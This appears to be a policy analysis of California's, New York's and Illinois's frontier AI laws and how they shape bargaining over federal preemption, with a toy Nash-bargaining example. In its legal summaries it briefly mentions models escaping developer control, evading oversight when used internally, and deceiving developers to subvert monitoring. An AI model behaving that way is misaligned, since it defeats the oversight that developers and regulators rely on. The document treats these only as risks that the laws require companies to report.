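# State frontier AI laws as bargaining leverage for a federal transparency law

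## The proposed trade between state authority and a federal law

The United States has no federal law governing how companies develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models. California and New York have each enacted their own, and since 2025 members of Congress, the White House, AI companies and advocacy groups have argued over whether national rules should replace such state laws. Much of the argument concerns a possible bargain in which Congress would require the largest developers to disclose how they deal with catastrophic risks, and states would lose some of their power to regulate those developers.

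### Frontier models and transparency laws

Both states define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to the small number of developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The California statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) also defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The New York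 State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same wording.

A transparency law makes developers publish how they assess and reduce such risks, and report serious incidents, but leaves the level of safety up to them. Analysts for the California State Assembly noted that a mid-2025 version of the California bill set no particular standards for companies' safety plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risk. A developer with a lax plan can therefore comply, as long as it publishes the plan and follows it. In 2024, California lawmakers passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for certain harms and required them to build in a way to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) attributes the later turn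 to transparency partly to the fight over that bill.

Newsom signed its successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. New York followed with the RAISE Act. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators amend it to track California's law more closely, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. As of December 2026, California's law is in force, but New York's does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

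### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt expressly, by stating in a statute which state laws it overrides. Courts can also infer preemption where federal regulation is so pervasive that it fills a field. Bullock (2025) gives nuclear power as an example in *AI Federalism*. Courts read the Atomic Energy Act as displacing state laws on the construction and operation of nuclear plants, but many other state laws about those plants survived.

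How much the states lose depends largely on whether a federal law is a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. Suppose Congress adopted California's deadline of 15 days for developers to report a serious incident. New York, which requires a report within 72 hours, could keep its shorter deadline only if the federal law were a floor. American law on medical devices works as a ceiling, since states may not impose requirements that differ from the federal ones, but Bullock points out that this broad ban is part of a very intricate system of federal regulation. A ceiling in a federal law with few requirements would instead stop states from acting where the federal government had done little.

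### What each side would give up

Republicans who wanted to stop states from regulating AI had already failed once with a proposal that offered nothing in exchange. In November 2025, Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that any new attempt would probably have to include some real federal AI policy. He thought this gave people who had waited years for such a policy a chance to get one, but that the chance would most likely lead to nothing.

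He preferred that the scope of preemption match the scope of the federal rules nearly one to one. If Congress enacted whistleblower protections and transparency rules for frontier developers, it would override the parts of SB 53 on those two subjects, along with similar laws in other states, but not state rules on self-driving cars.

Other versions would preempt a wider range of state laws. The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a mandatory federal transparency regime with slightly stronger requirements than the existing state laws. In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws in four categories for three years: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and "mental health." Most of these have little to do with catastrophic risk. Such a deal could seem like a small concession to someone who worries mainly about frontier models, but a large one to someone who worries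 about discrimination by software. This is one reason groups that all favor AI regulation may disagree about a given bill.

Many supporters of the 2025 proposal said Congress would preempt state laws first and write federal rules later. Bullock objected that this order would weaken the political incentive to write the federal rules at all.

### The parties and their aims

Safety advocates are organizations and writers who want rules against catastrophic risk from frontier models. Two such groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53 with Economic Security California Action, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature (2025). Both signed a letter to US Senate leaders in September 2026, along with Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 17 other organizations. The signatories asked for mandatory government safety standards, mandatory independent audits,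 and a federal floor that lets states add their own rules. They called these demands the minimum they would expect, and urged Congress not to give up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards."

A federal law that required only transparency and stopped states from going further would meet none of those conditions. Still, a public letter is an opening position, and the signatories might settle for less if a bill were close to passing.

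AI companies have more to gain from a single set of national rules, since they would not have to track the laws of many states. The leading developers could also concede transparency fairly easily because, as Phillips-Robins and Singer note, they already published some of the required information voluntarily. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, by Shen and Lim, describes companies as divided over SB 53, with Anthropic an early supporter that would still prefer a consistent federal approach. Elon Musk's company xAI went to court in April 2026 to block a Colorado AI law.

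Anthropic's position is unclear. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, quotes the company's argument that preemption should be "construed narrowly," with doubtful cases decided in favor of the states. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the same subject, and warned that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later.

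The White House has pressed hardest for preemption. An executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and set up a Department of Justice task force to sue states over their AI laws. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens." Its view of frontier risk has since shifted. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces the change to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because it could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities. By December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Now that the administration wants external audits, it may seek different terms in a negotiation than it would have when it wanted only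 to remove state rules.

In Congress, the main argument for federal rules has been uniformity. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with cosponsors from both parties. The sponsors' summary said the bill would set national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports and avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Some Democrats reject this argument. Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs a House commission on AI, denounced "any and all efforts to" preempt the states. In June, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Obernolte released a draft that would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years. But by December she had a revised FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte's formal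 backing, that would leave stronger state laws in place.

State legislators want to protect their own residents, and Phillips-Robins and Singer found that they also hope their laws will become de facto national standards, which companies follow across the country although no federal law requires it. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states. Hochul wrote that the federal government did not care about protecting people from AI's harms, and presented New York as setting the national standard instead (City & State, 2025). However, both the California and New York laws allow state officials to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule if that rule is at least roughly as strict.

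### Why safety advocates have a say

Safety advocates influence Congress through senators who agree with them or who would be hurt politically by ignoring them. Senate rules make these senators powerful even when they are a minority.

Most bills cannot reach a final vote in the Senate until 60 of its 100 members agree to end debate. By refusing to end debate, which is called a filibuster, 41 senators can in practice stop a bill that a majority supports (Mesa, 2026, *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*). Budget reconciliation bills need only a simple majority, but they must deal with spending and taxes. Supporters of preemption tried that route in 2025, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove their provision.

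When Bullock wrote, Republicans needed seven Democratic senators to reach the 60 votes that would overcome a filibuster of a preemption bill. After the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027 (Greene, 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?*), leaving Republicans with 44. Even with every Republican's support, a preemption bill would then need 16 Democrats. Democratic leaders, who will decide which bills come to a vote, would also have to agree to bring it to the floor.

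The same vote counts make a strong federal safety law hard to pass. Democrats will be four votes short of 60, and President Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Each side can therefore stop the other's preferred bill, so any law that passes will probably contain something for both.

The 60-vote rule could change. A simple majority of senators can abolish it by setting a new precedent, although the Democrats' choice of Chuck Schumer as leader on December 1 leaves it in place for now. Senators Jeff Merkley and Steve Daines have proposed a package that would let bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority. The package needs 67 votes. If adopted, it would make a bipartisan compromise on AI easier to pass and make it harder for a minority to protect the state laws.

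Deadlock favors the states because their laws stay in force if Congress does nothing. The president cannot simply cancel them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025 on that ground. Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, similarly concludes that only Congress can preempt state laws broadly, because a lawsuit attacks one law at a time and the challenger must prove it unconstitutional.

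State laws are the default when Congress is stuck, but the administration can still help weaken them through lawsuits. After xAI sued over the Colorado law, the Department of Justice joined the case. The state agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked enforcement three days later. Colorado legislators then moved to replace the law with a narrower one.

### The question as of December 2026

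Congress has not enacted a federal frontier law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier bills as of December 4, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and his colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The strongest bills therefore omit the original trade, a federal law in exchange for limits on state authority, though it could return as soon as their sponsors seek Republican votes and a presidential signature.

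Safety advocates have to judge whether the laws that California and New York have enacted strengthen their bargaining position in negotiations over a federal law. If so, they also have to decide whether to settle while they have something to trade or wait, on the view that matching state laws may already give the country most of what a federal transparency law would.

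## How California's and New York's laws were aligned

California and New York began with quite different bills. California finalized its text first, in September 2025, and New York then replaced its bill with one that used most of California's wording. Safety advocates now have two laws with nearly the same requirements, but New York's legislators had originally voted to require more.

### What SB 53 requires

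SB 53 sets two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and refrain from punishing certain whistleblowers. Large frontier developers, with revenue above the $500 million line, must also publish a safety framework. Only large developers face civil penalties under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). A smaller frontier developer that concealed a critical safety incident would be breaking the law, but the attorney general could not fine it under SB 53.

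The framework must cover ten subjects. A company has to explain how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it reviews those steps before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must describe how it protects unreleased models' weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief could use to run a copy. It must also address the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. Companies must review their frameworks every year. They can loosen their commitments if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

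The report that accompanies a new model gives basic facts such as its release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. For risks from internal use of its models, a company must instead send a summary to the California Office of Emergency Services, which keeps it confidential. The company does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

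Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign government could copy a leading model's weights without creating a reportable incident, as long as no such harm followed. Developers must report one kind of incident even if it causes no harm: a model deceiving them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

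The whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

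The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to file a required incident report, makes a materially misleading statement about its risks or doesn't follow its own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue, so a single penalty would probably matter less than the publicity around the case.

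### What California dropped

Earlier versions of SB 53 were stricter. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a September 11 hearing, lists the changes legislators made to answer opponents. They dropped a requirement for annual independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Companies would no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they used internally.

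Legislators also took away the attorney general's power to use regulations to change which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them. The department must follow any definition in federal law that is consistent with the act's purposes.

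Some of the industry still opposed the bill after these concessions. Anthropic supported it, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress did not. Three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further, although the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes. The State Senate gave final approval on September 13 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

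### The bill New York passed in June 2025

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which the State Senate passed on June 12, 2025. In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) compared AI without safeguards to a car with no seatbelts or airbags.

Unlike SB 53, the bill would have limited what companies could release. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) bars large developers from releasing any model that poses an "unreasonable risk of critical harm." It defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. It also requires developers to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment. The attorney general could therefore have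 sued a company on the ground that its model was too dangerous to release, even if the company had published an honest safety plan and followed it.

The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, regardless of their revenue. It also counted some smaller models as frontier models if a developer had trained them on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. Developers had to keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for outsiders to replicate them, and the attorney general could demand a nearly unredacted copy of the safety plan. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

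Accounts of New York's bill differ because legislators printed several versions. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists annual independent audits and a section on whistleblowers among the provisions that the later amendments removed. Both appear in an earlier print, S 6953-A, but not in the B print that the legislature passed. Legislators had already dropped them by June, so they were not among the provisions given up to match California's law.

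### How Hochul changed the law after signing it

New York governors can get a bill changed after they sign it, through a chapter amendment. The governor and legislative leaders agree on the changes before the signing. The governor then signs the original bill, and the legislature passes a second bill with the changes in the next session. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, calls the governor's ability to ask for amendments unique.

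The governor can bargain for changes because legislators who reject them risk a veto. But once the governor signs, the original bill is law, and the governor has to rely on the legislature to pass a second bill that makes the changes.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. In an accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." She also recorded her agreement with the legislature to amend it. The amendments were still only an agreement when she signed the act, although Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* treats them as part of what she signed that day. Bores introduced them on January 6, 2026, in a bill that repealed and replaced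 the entire original article (New York State Legislature, 2026). Hochul signed that bill on March 27.

The original act was to take effect on March 19, 90 days after it became law and eight days before Hochul signed the replacement. The replacement moved the effective date to January 1, 2027.

### What now matches and what still differs

The New York State Legislature copied California's definitions of a frontier model, a large developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident almost word for word. The main remaining differences are in deadlines and the powers of the state's regulator.

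| Provision | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same |
| Safety framework | Ten subjects, reviewed yearly | Same subjects, described "in detail" |
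| Report with each new model | Required | Same |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the state agrees to |
| Incident posing imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Same |
| Other critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one has occurred |
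| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to make rules | Only to accept federal incident-reporting rules as equivalent | General power to implement the act, including new reporting duties |
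| Registration and fees | None | Statement renewed at least every two years, plus a share of the office's costs |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

California requires a company to describe in its framework how it "approaches" each subject, while New York uses the word "handles." Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, thinks the change may have no practical effect, or may at most suggest that New York expects more evidence of what companies actually do. New York also exempts universities doing academic research, and applies its law only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. That limit probably excludes few large commercial models.

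New York's rulemaking power could make the two laws diverge again. The new office can consider additional duties to report or publish information, such as what a company learned after an incident. California's agencies could do the same only if the legislature passed another bill. From January 2028, the New York office must also publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the act. Cooley notes that the Department of Financial Services is an active regulator that already receives reports of cybersecurity incidents from the companies it oversees.

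### What New York gave up and what it gained

The largest concession was dropping the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Hochul's complaint about specificity is partly justified here, because the bill did not define "unreasonable" and a court would have had to decide how much risk was acceptable in a technology with little track record. But the ban was the only provision in either state's bill that would have let officials challenge a release because the model itself was too dangerous. Under the final act, New York can penalize a developer for missing or misleading documents, late reports or failing to follow its framework, but not for taking too much risk.

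New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline but also accepted California's narrower definition of an incident, so companies have to report fewer events. The June bill would have required them to report the theft of model weights, or a critical failure of their technical controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final act generally requires a report only after death, injury or catastrophic harm, except in cases of deception by a model.

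Maximum penalties fell by 90%, and the final act no longer covers models made by distillation as a separate category. It also omits the attorney general's right to demand the nearly unredacted safety plan. The June bill let the attorney general ask a court for an order to stop a violation. Gluck's chart lists such orders among the remedies in the final law, but the law's section on violations provides only for fines.

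In return, New York got some duties that its own bill had lacked. Companies must publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The final act also covers smaller disasters, lowering the threshold from 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50. Gluck points out that it also drops language that would have limited a developer's responsibility when someone else used its model to cause harm. The June bill counted such harm only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it and the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities.

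New York also gained a regulator, and large developers must pay its operating costs in proportional shares. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies their owners and contacts. The fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, so the requirement is more useful for identifying the companies the state regulates than for deterring a determined one.

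Most importantly for the sponsors, the act was signed. They presented the outcome as a victory in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), which said that the act set "a new floor for AI safety" and had passed despite millions of dollars in lobbying by technology companies. Sponsors have an obvious reason to describe a compromise this way, but the final act did keep a shorter reporting deadline and a stronger regulator than California's.

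### Illinois adds audits

Illinois enacted the third law of this kind, SB 315, in 2026. The State Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 22, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 7. Several other law firms give July 6, and the local news service Capitol News Illinois reported that he signed it on a Monday, which fits July 6.

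The Illinois audit law applies its heaviest duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and requires them to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Where California and New York differ, Illinois mostly took the stricter rule. It sets the same 72-hour deadline for incident reports as New York, and the same penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also protects whistleblowers and requires confidential channels for their reports, as California does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

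The main addition in Illinois's law is a requirement that large developers hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call this a significant step beyond California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Under those two laws, a state would probably learn that a company had broken its own framework only from the company, a whistleblower or an incident. An auditor could find the breach first. But a compliance audit does not establish that a model is safe, and a company with a permissive framework could pass.

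Legislators in California and New York both considered requiring audits but dropped the requirement before their bills passed. The Illinois law includes it, which suggests that the California text became a base that other states could add to, even after New York had given up provisions to match it. Pritzker presented the Illinois law partly as a response to federal inaction, saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation." In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, the bill's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, stressed its bipartisan support.

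The Illinois law takes effect in two stages. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure requirement and whistleblower duties begin on January 1, 2027, the same day New York's law takes effect. The duties to maintain a safety framework and undergo audits begin on January 1, 2028, two years before audits would have started under the clause California dropped.

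## What it means for a state law to give leverage

The laws in California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers whether or not anyone negotiates a federal law. They give safety advocates leverage only if they also help advocates get better terms in a federal law, which depends on what advocates and companies would each have if Congress passed nothing.

### Fallbacks and the bargaining range

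A party's fallback is what it gets if there is no deal. Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton popularized the idea in *Getting to Yes* as the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement," or BATNA. Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, says the concept's great virtue is making negotiators ask of any proposed deal, "as compared to what?"

Economists had used the concept earlier, including in *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash 1950), which considers two people who could both gain from any of several deals. Nash measured each person's gain against their fallback, meaning what they would have without a deal. Under his assumptions, the two agree on the deal that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. If one person's fallback improves, that person usually ends up with more.

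A party's reservation point is the worst deal it would still accept, one just better than its fallback. The bargaining range contains every deal that both sides prefer to their fallbacks. In an example from an Ivey Business Journal article, Joe is selling a condo and already has an offer of $450,000, and Betty would pay him up to $500,000. Both would prefer any price between those two figures to no deal. If Joe instead had an offer of $500,000 and Betty could buy what she wanted elsewhere for $450,000, no price would suit them both.

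When there is a range of prices both sides would accept, their fallbacks don't determine the exact price. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, noted that at any point within the range, at least one side would have accepted less. The result depends on who can convincingly refuse to move. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

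### Four effects of a state law

State laws give advocates a better fallback if negotiations in Congress fail. Before California enacted SB 53, failure would have left the country with no law requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Advocates can now reject a federal bill that is weaker than the state laws and keep those laws, which also makes their threat to reject it more credible.

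State laws also impose compliance costs that companies might make concessions to remove, but a federal law would remove only the cost of meeting duplicate requirements. If Congress copied SB 53, a developer would still have to write a safety framework and report incidents, so it would save little of what it spends complying with California's law.

The prospect of further laws may matter more to companies. Once one state has acted, legislators elsewhere know that such a bill can pass, and they can copy it and add to it, as Illinois did with audits. Schelling observed that many threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would hurt whoever made them, as when a union threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour. Further state laws are a more credible prospect because many legislators want to pass them anyway.

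A threat of this kind can work before anyone carries it out. The Ivey Business Journal describes how Edgar Bronfman, former head of the drinks company Seagram, sought compensation from Swiss banks for Holocaust survivors whose families had held accounts there. The bankers at first rebuffed him. Eight months later they faced lawsuits, possible divestment by American pension funds and the loss of public finance business in states including California and New York. The Swiss eventually agreed to pay $1.25 billion as part of a settlement.

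Finally, a state law gives Congress definitions and thresholds to copy and a statute that already works to point to. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, reviewed the three states' laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and judged mandatory transparency the right starting point for a fast-changing technology. Endorsements like this one may help a federal bill pass.

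However, supplying text is not leverage, because Congress can use it without giving anything in return. A senator could copy SB 53 into a bill that overrides every state frontier law. A ready-made text could even work against the advocates who helped write it. Schelling thought negotiators hold firm more easily at a round figure such as $2.00 than at $2.02, and companies may likewise find it easy to hold firm at "no more than California requires."

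### The theory of defensive preemption

In *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, DeShazo and Freeman (2007) use "defensive preemption theory" to explain why companies that dislike regulation sometimes ask Congress for it. According to the theory, once states begin to regulate an industry, the industry seeks a federal ceiling to protect itself from state rules. DeShazo and Freeman trace the argument to Elliott, Ackerman and Millian, who wrote in 1985 that inconsistent state rules could lead an industry to lobby for uniform federal ones, citing early federal air pollution laws as evidence.

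DeShazo and Freeman added that state action can lead supporters of regulation, as well as industry, to turn to Congress. In their case study of climate policy, state measures worried industry but left environmentalists unsatisfied, so both groups wanted a federal law. They called this "hitting the regulatory sweet spot." It requires state laws that are burdensome enough for companies to want them gone but limited enough that advocates still need Congress to act.

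The companies in the 1985 account worried both that state laws were inconsistent and that they were becoming stricter. Matching state laws would remove the inconsistency, but companies may still fear that all the states will later become stricter together.

The theory is better at explaining why an industry asks for a federal law than at predicting whether it gets one. DeShazo and Freeman expected Congress to soon pass climate legislation with tradable emission permits. Seven years later, *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (Johnston 2014) tried to explain why Congress had not acted.

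Johnston also disputes the usual accounts of how environmental law became federal. He argues that older, heavily polluted states were already regulating air pollution, and that federal minimum standards protected their industries from competition from less developed states. Industry and labor in the polluted states so had reason to support the standards. If he is right, fear of inconsistent state laws may have mattered less than Elliott and his coauthors thought.

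His explanation fits frontier AI less well. A factory could escape a state's pollution rules by moving, but a developer that moved its offices out of New York would still be subject to the RAISE Act if it offered its models in New York. A state therefore has less to gain from forcing its own rules on other states. Demand for a federal AI law would more plausibly come from companies that want to avoid many different state laws, but the history of air pollution is weak evidence that this wish will be strong enough.

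### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. They show how good or bad each outcome is for safety advocates and for frontier developers, with each group treated as a single party. We can predict whether a party accepts a deal by comparing the numbers within its column.

| Outcome | Advocates | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| No federal law and no state laws | 0 | 0 |
| No federal law, state laws likely to conflict | 4 | −5 |
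| No federal law, state laws converging | 4 | −2 |
| Federal copy of SB 53 that bars further state laws | 2 | −1 |
| Federal law with audits and rulemaking that bars further state laws | 6 | −3 |

If no state had acted, companies would reject both federal laws, because either would leave them worse off than having no rules. Advocates would gladly accept either one but would have nothing to offer companies in return.

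Now suppose that states have passed laws and seem likely to pass more that conflict. The companies' fallback drops to −5, of which 1 is the cost of complying with present laws and 4 is the expected cost of conflicting ones. The advocates' fallback rises to 4. They now refuse the federal copy of SB 53, which is worth only 2 to them because it would end their chance of winning stronger laws in the states. But both sides accept the federal law with audits and rulemaking, because advocates get 6 instead of 4 and companies lose 3 instead of 5.

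The copy of SB 53 would cost companies 1, the same as the laws they already follow, so they would gain from it only because it ends the risk of conflicting laws. In this example, then, most of what advocates can offer companies is relief from laws that no state has yet passed.

Suppose next that states converge on nearly the same text, and the expected cost of conflict falls from 4 to 1. The companies' fallback improves to −2, so they now refuse the stronger law, which would leave them at −3. They would still accept the copy, but advocates would not. With no deal, advocates end up with 4 instead of 6.

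Alignment may also improve the advocates' fallback. In October 2025, before New York had signed its law, MultiState suggested that aligning it with California's would help answer the complaint that a patchwork of state laws made preemption necessary. If matching laws were harder to preempt for this reason, the value of the fallback might rise from 4 to 5. Advocates could then refuse a weak bill more comfortably, but alignment would also make the state laws less valuable to trade, and companies would still refuse the stronger bill.

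### What the result depends on

Companies accept the stronger law only if the expected cost of conflicting laws is above 2. The expected cost is the chance of conflicting laws multiplied by the harm they would do to companies. If that harm is 10, a 40% chance gives the original figure of 4, and a 10% chance gives 1. Companies no longer accept the deal once the chance falls to 20%. The case for leverage therefore depends partly on a forecast of what state legislatures will do, and companies and advocates may forecast differently.

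Aligning the frontier laws may also leave most of the patchwork of state AI laws in place. MultiState counted 1,102 AI-related bills in the states in 2025, and only about a dozen dealt with AI safety. There were 33 broad consumer protection bills, and 320 bills concerned deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Many of these would not affect frontier developers much. But if companies mainly want relief from other kinds of AI law, they may still make concessions to get preemption after the frontier laws match. Safety advocates would then be trading away laws that other groups had worked for.

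The effect of convergence also depends on which text the states adopt. Suppose they all adopted Illinois's audits, which raised the cost of complying from 1 to 2.5 and the value of the advocates' fallback from 4 to 5.5. Even with the expected cost of conflict at 1, the companies' fallback would be −3.5, so they would again prefer the stronger federal law, at −3. Advocates would still slightly prefer it. In the original example, convergence removes the deal because the states settle on duties that cost companies little.

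The advocates' fallback also depends on whether the state laws survive. If the laws are worth 5 to them while in force, and they see an 80% chance of keeping them, their fallback is worth 4. They should accept the copy of SB 53, worth 2, only if they think that chance is below 40%. The policy writer Leicht made a similar judgment about Dean Ball's proposal in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*. He favored a deal, but thought that writing SB 53 into federal law would not persuade safety advocates, because the risk of losing it did not seem high enough. He thought they would need at least something like light testing of models before release, or minimal regulation of the companies themselves.

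A further assumption is that Congress can choose only between two bills. Suppose it could make a law as strict as it liked, and that each unit of cost to companies, *x*, was worth two units to advocates. Nash's rule would then pick the value of *x* that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks:

(2*x* − 4)(5 − *x*)

With the original fallbacks of 4 and −5, the best value of *x* is 3.5, which gives advocates 7. If the expected cost of conflict falls by one unit, *x* falls to 3 and advocates get 6. If the advocates' fallback rises by one unit instead, *x* rises to 3.75 and they get 7.5. A one-unit change in the expected cost of conflict thus changes the advocates' payoff by twice as much as a one-unit change in their fallback. The two effects would be equal if each unit of cost to companies were worth only one unit to advocates.

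If the laws have fully converged, allowing intermediate bills still does not make a deal possible. Companies would accept only a burden below 2, and advocates would need a law that put a burden above 2 on companies. To reach a deal, negotiators would have to find provisions that advocates value highly and that burden companies little. They could also include other subjects, since Schelling noted that measures needing unanimous agreement can often start only if they are bundled.

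Real drafts already go beyond the two bills in the example. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that combined preemption of state AI laws with a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm). Advocates might value such a law at well over 6, but companies might find it much more costly than audits.

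### More than two bargainers

Nash assumed two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences. He also assumed that neither could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. None of these assumptions holds in the negotiation over AI laws. States can regulate developers without their agreement, and companies and the Department of Justice can sue to weaken the state laws.

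Each side also has to guess what the other would accept, and public arguments can complicate the guess. Companies that call the patchwork of state laws ruinous in order to win preemption also suggest that they would concede a lot to end it. When advocates reply that the state laws match, they give companies a reason to offer less.

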